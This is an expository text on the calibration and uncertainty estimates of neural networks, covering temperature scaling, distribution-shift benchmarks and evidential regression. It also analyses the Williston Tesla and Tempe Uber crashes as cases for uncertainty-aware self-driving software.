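Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct the digit network by adding the fooling images to its training set as an extra class, but the program still found new fooling images after many rounds of retraining. A car is unlikely to encounter images like these by accident, since each one came from a deliberate search. The experiment showed that a network could be highly confident about a meaningless image, but it did not measure how often networks would be confidently wrong about ordinary pictures.

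### Accurate but overconfident

In 2017 Chuan Guo and three colleagues at Cornell University measured how closely networks' confidence matched their accuracy for *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165. A five-layer network of a 1990s design had an ECE of 0.049, although it was less accurate. Most of the other networks they tested, on images and on text, had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

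*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* traces overconfidence to the late stage of training. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. Raising the confidence of a correct answer from 95% to 99.9% cuts the loss on that answer from 0.05 to 0.001. This does little harm on the training set, where almost no answers are wrong, but on new images the network also becomes more confident in its mistakes. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on those images got worse, so engineers who looked only at accuracy would have had good reason to keep training.

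Networks tended to be worse calibrated when they were deeper or wider, were trained with weaker penalties on large weights, or used batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals between layers to make training easier. The researchers did not claim that any of these factors caused the poor calibration.

### Why confidence grows far from the training data

A more basic problem affects networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% along almost any straight line away from the origin.

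A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by a steadily growing factor moves it from one region to another. It can't return to a region it has left, and there are only finitely many, so it eventually stays in one. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the score with the highest rate and the others grows without limit.

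Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. The confidence is 73% when the gap is 1, 99.3% when it is 5, and 99.995% when it is 10, after 20 units. This calculation doesn't depend on whether any training examples were nearby. Dividing all the scores by 2 only doubles the distance needed to reach 99.995%, to 40 units. The proof needs one mild condition, that no two classes have exactly the same slopes within a region.

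Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect directly. They multiplied images of random noise by growing factors until the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1. When they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, the network still assigned more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the images.

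The same network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test photographs and 80% on pictures of house numbers, none of which belonged to any of its classes. To reduce this overconfidence, the researchers trained a new network to give equal probabilities to noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. Its average confidence on house numbers was 26%, and its accuracy was no lower. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show different objects in a similar style, the average confidence was 76% with or without the extra training. Even the new network became overconfident when the noise was scaled up far enough. Hein and colleagues concluded that a full solution would need a different architecture. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, a Bayesian treatment of the last layer addressed this overconfidence in 2020, and the first of several methods based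 on distance from the training data appeared the same year.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides all the scores by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the lorry's scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0. The exponentials are then 7.4, 1.6 and 1, and the probabilities are 74%, 16% and 10%. The classes stay in the same order, so "lorry" is still the top class and the network's accuracy does not change. A temperature below 1 would raise the confidence instead.

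To choose T, an engineer finds the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled images held out from training. The network's weights stay fixed, and the search takes a fraction of a second. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, this reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013 and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 0.055 to 0.019. More flexible corrections usually did worse. One that fitted a matrix of adjustments raised the ECE of the 110-layer network to 0.255, because it had so many parameters that it overfitted the small set of held-out images.

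A single number worked well because most of the error was of one kind, a general excess of confidence. It cannot fix much else. A temperature can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, and it has only an incidental effect on which images get the highest confidence. (There is some effect with three or more classes. An image with scores of 2.6, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 93%, slightly below the lorry's, but with T = 2 it has 78%, which is above.)

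### The same idea for distances

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) extended recalibration to networks that predict quantities. Such a network might predict a 95% chance that the true distance is below 60 metres. The engineer checks these predictions against examples with known distances. If only 80 out of 100 true distances fall below the values that the network marked as 95%, the correction relabels 95% as 80%. The engineer repeats this at every probability level to get a curve from predicted to observed probabilities, then applies the curve to new predictions.

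For braking, the lower end of the curve matters more. If the network gives a 5% chance that an object is nearer than 40 metres, but true distances in the held-out data fall below the network's 5% point 15% of the time, the corrected chance is 15%. Very small probabilities are harder to correct because there are few examples to estimate them from. Only about one in 1,000 held-out distances should fall below the 0.1% point.

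Kuleshov and colleagues tested recalibration on the depth-estimation task that Kendall and Gal had used. The calibration error, measured as a sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies, fell from 0.055 to 0.024. On all eight small datasets, a recalibrated dropout network had a lower calibration error than an ensemble of five networks, though the ensembles were not recalibrated. The benefit for decisions was smaller. A simulated grocery business that ordered perishable stock earned about 1.3% more with recalibrated forecasts than with an ensemble's.

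The method guarantees calibration given enough data, provided new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. However, this calibration can be almost meaningless. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) describes a test on a network that locates objects in images. The researchers replaced the network's uncertainty estimates with random numbers, which looked almost perfectly calibrated after recalibration. The correction makes the intervals contain the truth at the right rate on average, even if easy cases get wide intervals and hard cases get narrow ones. Grouping the predictions by their stated spread and checking the errors in each group would reveal the problem.

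### The 2019 benchmark under distribution shift

Both corrections rely on held-out examples that resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. To test what happens when they don't, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained networks on clean data and measured their calibration as the test data became steadily less like the training data (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, 2019).

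In "Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits, tested a newsgroup classifier on posts about topics it had not been trained on, and randomly replaced some of the information in a set of 37 million online advertisements. They compared ordinary softmax with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks. They also tried versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they treat only the last layer as uncertain.

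The table shows the ECE on corrupted photographs. A quarter of the corrupted test sets had an ECE above the figure in the "upper quartile" columns.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
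| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling did better than the ensemble on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with a lower quartile of 0.022 against 0.031, but worse on more heavily corrupted ones. Good calibration on clean data therefore did not reliably predict good calibration on corrupted data.

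Suppose that on clear days the lorry's network gives typical images scores of 4, 1 and 0 and is right 74% of the time. A temperature of 2 makes its confidence correct. If its accuracy falls to 50% in fog but the scores stay the same, its confidence is still 74%, which is 24 percentage points too high. Correcting it would take a temperature of about 5, but on clear days this would give 50% confidence to answers that are right 74% of the time. No single temperature works for both conditions, and an engineer who has only clear-day images can't work out the temperature needed for fog. In practice the scores usually shrink somewhat in bad conditions, but not enough to correct the confidence.

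An ensemble can adjust its confidence for each image without such a correction. When its members disagree about a foggy image, averaging their probabilities lowers the confidence in the top answer. Doubling the width of a single network brought no improvement on moderately or heavily corrupted images, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more weights.

The results were less clear for data other than photographs. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made the median ECE worse, raising it from 0.097 to 0.113, and the ensemble, at 0.100, was no better than ordinary softmax. Variational inference performed best on shifted digits, but the researchers could not get it to work on ImageNet. In a test with DNA sequences, they trained networks on ten classes of bacteria and added 60 unfamiliar classes to the test data. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers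 with at least 90% confidence were right.

Ovadia and colleagues recommended ensembles as the most robust choice, and their image results support this. But they tested only classification, so their benchmark provides no direct evidence about distance estimates. Most of the shifts in the test data were also artificial, and real fog may affect a camera image differently from a filter applied afterwards.

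### What later architectures changed

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that newer networks no longer fitted the pattern reported in 2017. Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and a design called MLP-Mixer were among the best calibrated. Neither uses convolutions, the sliding filters of earlier image networks. Their calibration got worse as images became more corrupted, but more slowly than that of the other families.

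Larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. More training data did not explain the differences. One network had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether its initial training set contained 1.3 million or 300 million images. The researchers suspected that the architecture itself was important. They found that the architectures that were best calibrated on familiar images tended to remain so on unfamiliar ones. This does not contradict the 2019 benchmark, which compared different methods on the same architecture.

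The choice of bins could reverse some conclusions. Within one family of networks, the more accurate members looked better calibrated with some numbers of bins and worse calibrated with others. Minderer and colleagues also compared two networks that could decline difficult cases for a penalty. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, while the other had a slightly lower ECE, by 0.009. The more accurate network had the lower overall penalty unless it declined more than 70% of the cases.

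### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 some of the most accurate classifiers were underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three newer networks on clean ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

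On corrupted photographs the newer networks became less accurate, but their ECE went down, probably because the shift towards overconfidence partly offset their existing underconfidence. If ConvNeXt's whole calibration error on clean images was underconfidence, its average confidence was about 77%. A shift that lowered its accuracy to 77% without affecting its confidence would make it look perfectly calibrated. Correcting the network on clean images can therefore make its calibration worse on corrupted ones. If the correction raised its confidence to 86%, the same shift would leave it overconfident by 9 percentage points. Hekler and colleagues observed this effect in EVA, another of the newer networks, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption.

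The pattern did not hold for medical images. When the researchers retrained the networks to classify skin lesions, calibration got worse as corruption reduced accuracy, even for the newer designs. They suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on huge collections of similar photographs. A network's calibration on web photographs may therefore not hold after a carmaker retrains it on its own road images.

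Several studies from 2026 found that temperature scaling is still unreliable under distribution shift in current models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models for satellite images. At the highest level of corruption, temperature scaling raised the ECE of four models by 0.013 to 0.058 and lowered that of two others. Ensembles lowered the ECE of five of these six by 0.007 to 0.182. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that for CLIP and SigLIP, two models that match images to text, a temperature tuned on familiar data often fails under distribution shift. It proposes fitting the temperature on unlabelled new images so that the model's confidence matches that of a smaller network trained for the task. The smaller network tends to be somewhat overconfident on shifted data itself, so the adjusted confidence can only be as good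 as that network's.

Models that handle images, sound and text together have similar problems. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), corrupting all the inputs to four such models raised their average ECE from 0.058 to 0.105 and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence from 17% to 32%. These figures are approximate because the models labelled their own confidence as low, medium or high. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) used the models' internal probabilities instead and found an ECE between 0.12 and 0.26. Prompting the models to reason step by step made calibration worse, and six of the eight then had confidence at or near 100% however corrupted the input was.

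The measurements most relevant to driving are those of object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in an image and give each box a class and a confidence. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared several designs. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, had an ECE of 0.202 in clear weather and 0.284 in rain, and its ECE was also higher in fog, in snow and at night than on clear days. Detectors from the YOLO family, which do both in one step, kept a low ECE in all conditions, so the difference between designs was larger than the effect of rain on either.

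Poor calibration can also undermine methods for adapting a detector to new conditions. Many of these methods retrain the detector on its own most confident predictions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of this work, warns that this turns confident mistakes into training labels and discards correct detections that have low confidence.

A detector can become better calibrated without getting better at detecting objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier study in which recalibration improved the confidences of detectors on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made them worse at locating objects. In another study it cites, a detector tested on unfamiliar road images erred mostly by missing objects. A detector's ECE covers only the boxes it draws, so a pedestrian it misses entirely does not affect the score.

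## Road crashes and the case for uncertainty in self-driving cars, 2016 to 2020

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla drove into the side of a lorry at 119 kilometres per hour near Williston, Florida. The car's records contained no sign that its software had detected the lorry, and a detector gives no confidence score for an object it misses. Two years later, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her but kept changing its classification of her. The Tesla's driver and the pedestrian both died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes, and its reports help to show which failures a better uncertainty estimate could have prevented.

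### The Williston crash

The Tesla was running Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and adjusted its speed to the traffic ahead but relied on the driver to watch the road. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the car's path. Neither Autopilot nor the Tesla's driver braked, and the car went under the trailer, which tore off the car's roof. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

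Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times and followed it with a chime six times. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed the car driver to stop paying attention for long periods.

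*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) described the crash as a perception error, in which the car confused the white side of the trailer with bright sky. The NTSB report does not confirm this. The recovered camera images came from an unrelated event, and the other data showed only that the system had not registered the lorry as either a moving or a stationary object. The report gives a more basic explanation. Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. The road-safety regulator NHTSA, whose inquiry covered 43,781 Teslas, asked a dozen manufacturers about their automatic brakes, and none had designed them for crossing vehicles in models up to 2016.

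The Tesla's automatic brakes responded to an unclassified object only if the camera and the radar both detected it. If the network had labelled the trailer as sky with 70% confidence, an uncertainty map like Kendall and Gal's might have warned the rest of the system, but that warning alone would not have triggered the brakes, however well calibrated the uncertainty was. The problem persisted after the first crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how another Tesla hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019.

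### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 20 metres per second as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and its software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had detected it, and from the usual goal of its class, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the object's classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. It also gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

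| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Tracking history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None (lidar treats it as a new object) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Dropped |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Restarted at 4.2 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | Dropped at each switch |
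| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Dropped |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Restarted at 2.6 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Dropped |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Dropped |

The woman was walking across the road throughout, but Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her path, because Uber had not included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a marked crossing. The software would have had to predict her path from her measured movement, which required it to keep the same label for her for a while.

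At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around her. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far into the car's lane for that, and the software registered an emergency. It then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but no alert told the operator that it had begun.

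After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding fixed limits on how strongly and suddenly it braked. Because it could not, it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit the pedestrian at 63 kilometres per hour. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash.

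### What a better uncertainty estimate could have changed

A label that changes several times in about a second is a sign of uncertainty. If the software had passed on a probability for each class, the planner could have treated "pedestrian" as a possibility and slowed the car early. The car was about 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own braking limits. The one-second delay would not have applied, because it was for emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required exceeding those limits. A quarter of a second later, the car could no longer have stopped in time within the limits, but slowing down would still have given the pedestrian more time to get clear.

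A simpler change might have worked as well, because a series of positions moving steadily across the road indicates a crossing path whatever the object's label. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep the tracking history when a label changed, account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the earlier delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation does not show how much each one contributed, but none of these three changes added an uncertainty estimate.

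Several other failures had nothing to do with the network's confidence. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the test crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera that faced the operator, although regular checks could have revealed phone use.

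The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It attributed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators to an inadequate safety culture, and also listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing as contributing factors. An uncertainty alarm that sounded when the labels began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, might have made the operator look up. But people soon learn to ignore frequent alarms, so whether this one would have helped depends on how often labels alternated on ordinary trips.

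### Passing uncertainty from stage to stage

Driving software often works as a pipeline. A perception stage detects and labels objects, a prediction stage estimates where they will go, and a decision stage steers and brakes. The year before the Tempe crash, McAllister and colleagues argued that making each stage more accurate is necessary but not enough, because a small early mistake can become a disastrous one by the end. They wanted every stage to pass on the uncertainty of its outputs and to accept uncertain inputs from the stage before. Robotics researchers had long built components that output probabilities, but had paid much less attention to components that accept them as inputs.

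Their hypothetical example is a car approaching a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception stage detects the other car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the perception stage passes on only its best guesses, the prediction stage has no information pointing to a turn. Passing on probabilities instead lets the prediction stage calculate how likely a turn is, so the decision stage can slow the car as a precaution.

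Discarding the perception stage's uncertainty can hide a risk of collision from later stages. Suppose the perception stage gives a shape at the roadside a 60% chance of being a pedestrian and a 40% chance of being a signpost. To limit false alarms, the engineers have set it to report a pedestrian only at 70% or more, so the prediction stage receives "not a pedestrian" as if it were certain. The car calculates the risk of a collision as zero and drives on. Now suppose the perception stage passes on the 60% instead, and that 5% of pedestrians in this position would step out too close for the car to miss them unless it brakes now. If the car doesn't brake, the chance of a collision is 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%, which is 30 times the 0.1% threshold for stopping used earlier.

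By the same calculation, the car should brake if the chance of a pedestrian is above 2%. Lowering the reporting threshold from 70% to 2% would fix this case but not others. If only one pedestrian in 500 would step out, the right threshold would be 50%. The threshold depends on information that only the later stages have, so the perception stage cannot set it.

Probabilities passed from one stage to the next are difficult to combine. Suppose the network gives a 40% chance of a pedestrian in each of ten successive frames. If the frames were independent evidence and both possibilities were equally likely initially, the combined chance would be 1.7%, and the car would not brake. But if the network is making the same mistake in every frame, ten frames are worth little more than one, and the chance should stay near 40%. McAllister and colleagues listed the accumulation of errors from such approximations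 as an open problem. They also doubted that uncertainties from ensembles could be combined meaningfully along a pipeline, and recommended Bayesian networks for every stage. Three years later, McAllister and Gal published, with others, a planner that used an ensemble.

### Does uncertainty rise before a crash?

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) tested whether a network becomes more uncertain before a simulated car crashes. They used a single network, rather than a pipeline, to turn the image from a front camera into a steering angle. The data were 24,496 images from a driving simulator, with a fifth reserved for testing. One version of the network predicted the angle as a number, and the other chose among 200 quarter-degree intervals.

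To measure uncertainty they used Monte Carlo dropout with 128 runs per image. The images were small, only 66 by 200 pixels, and a desktop computer kept up with the simulator's six frames per second. For the version that chose among intervals, they calculated several measures from the runs, including *mutual information*:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

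Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If half the runs give a 100% probability to steering left and the other half give 100% to steering right, the average prediction is 50% for each direction, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each single prediction has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information, which is the difference between the two, is 1 bit. If every run instead gives 50% to each direction, both entropies are 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information therefore measures disagreement between runs, which is epistemic uncertainty, and excludes ambiguity that all the runs share.

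In the first test, the researchers drew the predicted steering direction on 200 randomly chosen test images and labelled an image unsafe if about three seconds of travel in that direction would take the car off the road. They checked how well different uncertainty thresholds separated unsafe images from safe ones. In the second test, they let the network drive and recorded its uncertainty before crashes. Mutual information changed significantly up to five seconds before a crash. The simulated car drove at about 24 kilometres per hour, so it travelled about 34 metres in five seconds, far more than it needed to stop.

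The paper's abstract describes this as predicting crashes, but its introduction calls the results preliminary, which seems more accurate. A signal that rises before crashes is useful only if it rarely rises at other times. If a car drives 100 hours between crashes and its alarm sounds falsely 1% of the time, there is an hour of false alarms for every crash. Uber had delayed its cars' braking because it feared false alarms.

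### Planning with an ensemble that disagrees

After a warning, the car must still choose what to do. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used uncertainty to help choose the car's path. They trained an ensemble of networks on recordings of expert drivers. For a scene x, each network k gives any proposed path y a score, log q(k)(y | x), which is high if an expert would probably have driven that way. If the networks' scores for a path vary widely, the scene is probably unfamiliar.

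Their most cautious planner, called robust imitative planning, judges each path by its lowest score and picks the path for which that score is highest:

chosen path = arg max over y of [ min over k of log q(k)(y | x) ]

A second term, left out here, favours paths that end near the destination. Suppose three networks score a swerve at −1, −2 and −12, and a gentle slowdown at −4, −5 and −5. A car that used only the first network would swerve. The cautious planner compares the worst scores, −12 and −5, and slows down. A milder version compares the averages, −5 and −4.7, and also slows down, but by a narrow margin.

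The researchers first tested the planners on nuScenes, a collection of real drives in Boston and Singapore. The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the end of the planned path and where the human driver actually went.

| Planner | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 8.22 | 8.91 |
| Ensemble, highest score | 7.92 | 8.39 |
| Ensemble, average score | 7.62 | 8.19 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 7.45 | 8.09 |

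The second and fourth rows both use an ensemble, so the difference between them shows the effect of caution alone. Caution reduced the error by 6% in Boston and 4% in Singapore. The test used recordings, in which the car's plans could not change what happened next, so it could not show whether a car would recover from a mistake.

Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of simulated road scenes unlike those in the training data. Their planners outperformed all the earlier methods in the comparison, but the researchers claim only that the approach can detect and recover from "some" distribution shifts. A variant queries an expert driver when its uncertainty is too high and learns from the response.

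The cautious planner judges each path by its lowest score, so it can reject a dangerous swerve only if at least one network scores it low. All the networks may score it high, just as those in an ensemble trained on digits all classified the letter I as a 1. Adding networks makes a low score more likely, but it also allows one badly fitted network to rule out every sensible path. The researchers suggest that a softer rule, which considers a fraction of the lowest scores, may be more useful in such cases.

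### From simulation to the road

Neither group used its network to drive a real car. A simulator contains only the unusual situations its designers thought of, and its images lack much of the glare, dirt and sensor noise of a real road. Good results in a simulator may therefore be weak evidence of how a network would perform in situations as rare as those that lead to fatal crashes.

Rare events are also hard to study through road testing. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if none of those trips had involved a crash, engineers could have concluded only that the chance of one was probably below about 1 in 17,000 per trip. A simulator can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without hurting anyone, and engineers can check some of the results on a test track. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, recreated the Tempe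 crash with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. An ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it, broadly as Volvo's simulation had predicted.

These replies are convincing for hazards that engineers already know about. One such hazard was pedestrians crossing mid-block, whom Uber's operators had encountered on the road and trained for, so a simulator could have exposed the problem before anyone was hurt. The replies are weaker for unfamiliar hazards, which are the main reason for measuring epistemic uncertainty. Volvo's simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it could not test how the car would behave when they failed to.

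Later tests have supplied some of the missing evidence, but those of object detectors in bad weather and on unfamiliar roads examined only the perception stage. They do not show whether a car that acted on the detectors' confidence estimates would crash less often.

The computing time needed for repeated runs also remained an obstacle. Michelmore and colleagues could run their network 128 times per image because their images were tiny and their simulator slow, but a real car has several cameras that produce far larger images.

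## The MIT method of 2020, deep evidential regression

In 2020 Alexander Amini, Wilko Schwarting, Ava Soleimany and Daniela Rus, of MIT and Harvard, published *deep evidential regression*, a method that lets a network estimate a distance and both kinds of uncertainty about it in a single run. The network trains only on ordinary examples with known answers. Some earlier methods also needed pictures of unfamiliar things, and a carmaker can't collect pictures of everything its cars might meet. Amini and colleagues took their central idea from two classification methods that other researchers had published in 2018.

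### Evidence for each class

A softmax classifier returns a single set of probabilities, one for each class. An *evidential network* returns, in one run, the parameters of a distribution over many possible sets of probabilities. For classes the usual choice is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which has one positive parameter, α(k), for each class k. When every parameter is 1, all sets of probabilities are equally likely. Each observed example of a class then adds 1 to that class's parameter. If S is the sum of the parameters, the average probability of class k and the variance of that probability are

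p(k) = α(k) / S

variance of p(k) = p(k) × (1 − p(k)) / (S + 1)

A coin that has landed heads 99 times and tails 99 times has parameters of 100 and 100. The probability of heads is 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. For someone who speaks no Swahili, the two possible meanings of *kichwa* have parameters of 1 and 1. The probability of each is again 50%, but the standard deviation is 29 points. An ordinary classifier would return only 50% in both cases, without the standard deviation.

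Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained a network to output these parameters. They replaced the softmax layer with one whose outputs are never negative, and treated each output as an amount of evidence, e(k), with α(k) = e(k) + 1. Their measure of uncertainty is K / S, where K is the number of classes. If a network with ten classes outputs 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, S is 50, the uncertainty is 0.2 and the probability of the favoured class is 41/50, or 82%. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1 and each class has a probability of 10%.

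Training minimizes the squared error of the probabilities plus their variance:

Σ [ (y(k) − p(k))² + p(k) × (1 − p(k)) / (S + 1) ]

Here y(k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. More evidence makes the variance smaller, so a network could lower this loss by producing evidence for every class, as long as the correct class got the most. A second term therefore penalizes evidence for the wrong classes. For example, if a round loop counts as evidence for a zero, the penalty weakens that evidence when the loop belongs to a six. The penalty starts weak and reaches full strength after ten passes through the training data, because a strong penalty at the start could cause the network to get stuck producing no evidence for difficult images.

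In one test, the network trained on photographs of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and lorries, then received photographs of cats, deer, birds, cars and aeroplanes. It spread its probabilities over the five training classes much more evenly than dropout, an ensemble or several Bayesian networks did. On the familiar classes, its accuracy was 83%, compared with 84% for dropout and 79% for the ensemble. That accuracy rose towards 100% as Sensoy and colleagues rejected more of the uncertain answers, which is the more useful result because a network that was uncertain about everything would also have done well on the unfamiliar photographs.

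The other method from 2018 trains a network on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) gave their network a different target for each kind. The target for a familiar image was a Dirichlet distribution concentrated on the correct class, and the target for an unfamiliar image was the flat distribution, with every parameter at 1. They hoped that a familiar but ambiguous image would then produce a distribution concentrated midway between the classes, which has the same average probabilities as the flat one but a much smaller spread.

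To test this, they added heavy noise to handwritten digits and measured how well different measures of uncertainty separated them from characters in other alphabets. An ordinary network's probabilities gave an AUROC of only 0.584, little better than guessing, because the noise had made the digits ambiguous too. The spread of the Dirichlet distribution gave 0.998. The advantage over dropout was smaller on clean photographs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting photographs of other everyday objects was 0.946, compared with 0.892 for dropout.

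However, someone has to choose the unfamiliar images for training. The network that Hein and colleagues trained to be unsure about noise was still overconfident about some unfamiliar photographs. Malinin and Gales chose their training images more carefully, but a network trained to be unsure about one set of unfamiliar images may still be confident about another.

Sensoy's penalty has no direct counterpart for a distance. It removes evidence for every class except the correct one, but a distance has infinitely many wrong values. It also pulls the network towards a state of zero evidence, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that state is undefined for the distribution that Amini and colleagues chose. They tried a state of almost zero evidence instead, but the results depended so heavily on the exact value chosen that they could not get the effect they wanted.

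### Four outputs for one distance

A mean-variance network assumes that the measured distance follows a Gaussian curve, and it outputs one mean, μ, and one variance, σ². Deep evidential regression keeps the Gaussian curve but treats μ and σ² as unknown. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a distribution over both, the *Normal Inverse-Gamma distribution*:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

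μ ~ Normal(γ, σ² / ν)

A program could draw a variance from the first line and then a mean from the second, which would give it one complete Gaussian curve for the distance. Many such draws would resemble the answers of an ensemble with many members. But nobody has to draw anything, because simple formulas give the averages:

prediction = γ

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν × (α − 1))

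Suppose the network returns γ = 20 metres, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8. The predicted distance is 20 metres, the aleatoric variance is 8 / 2 = 4 and the epistemic variance is 8 / (4 × 2) = 1. The total variance is 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 metres. The ensemble of five networks in the earlier example also predicted 20 metres with an aleatoric variance of 4, but its epistemic variance was 2.

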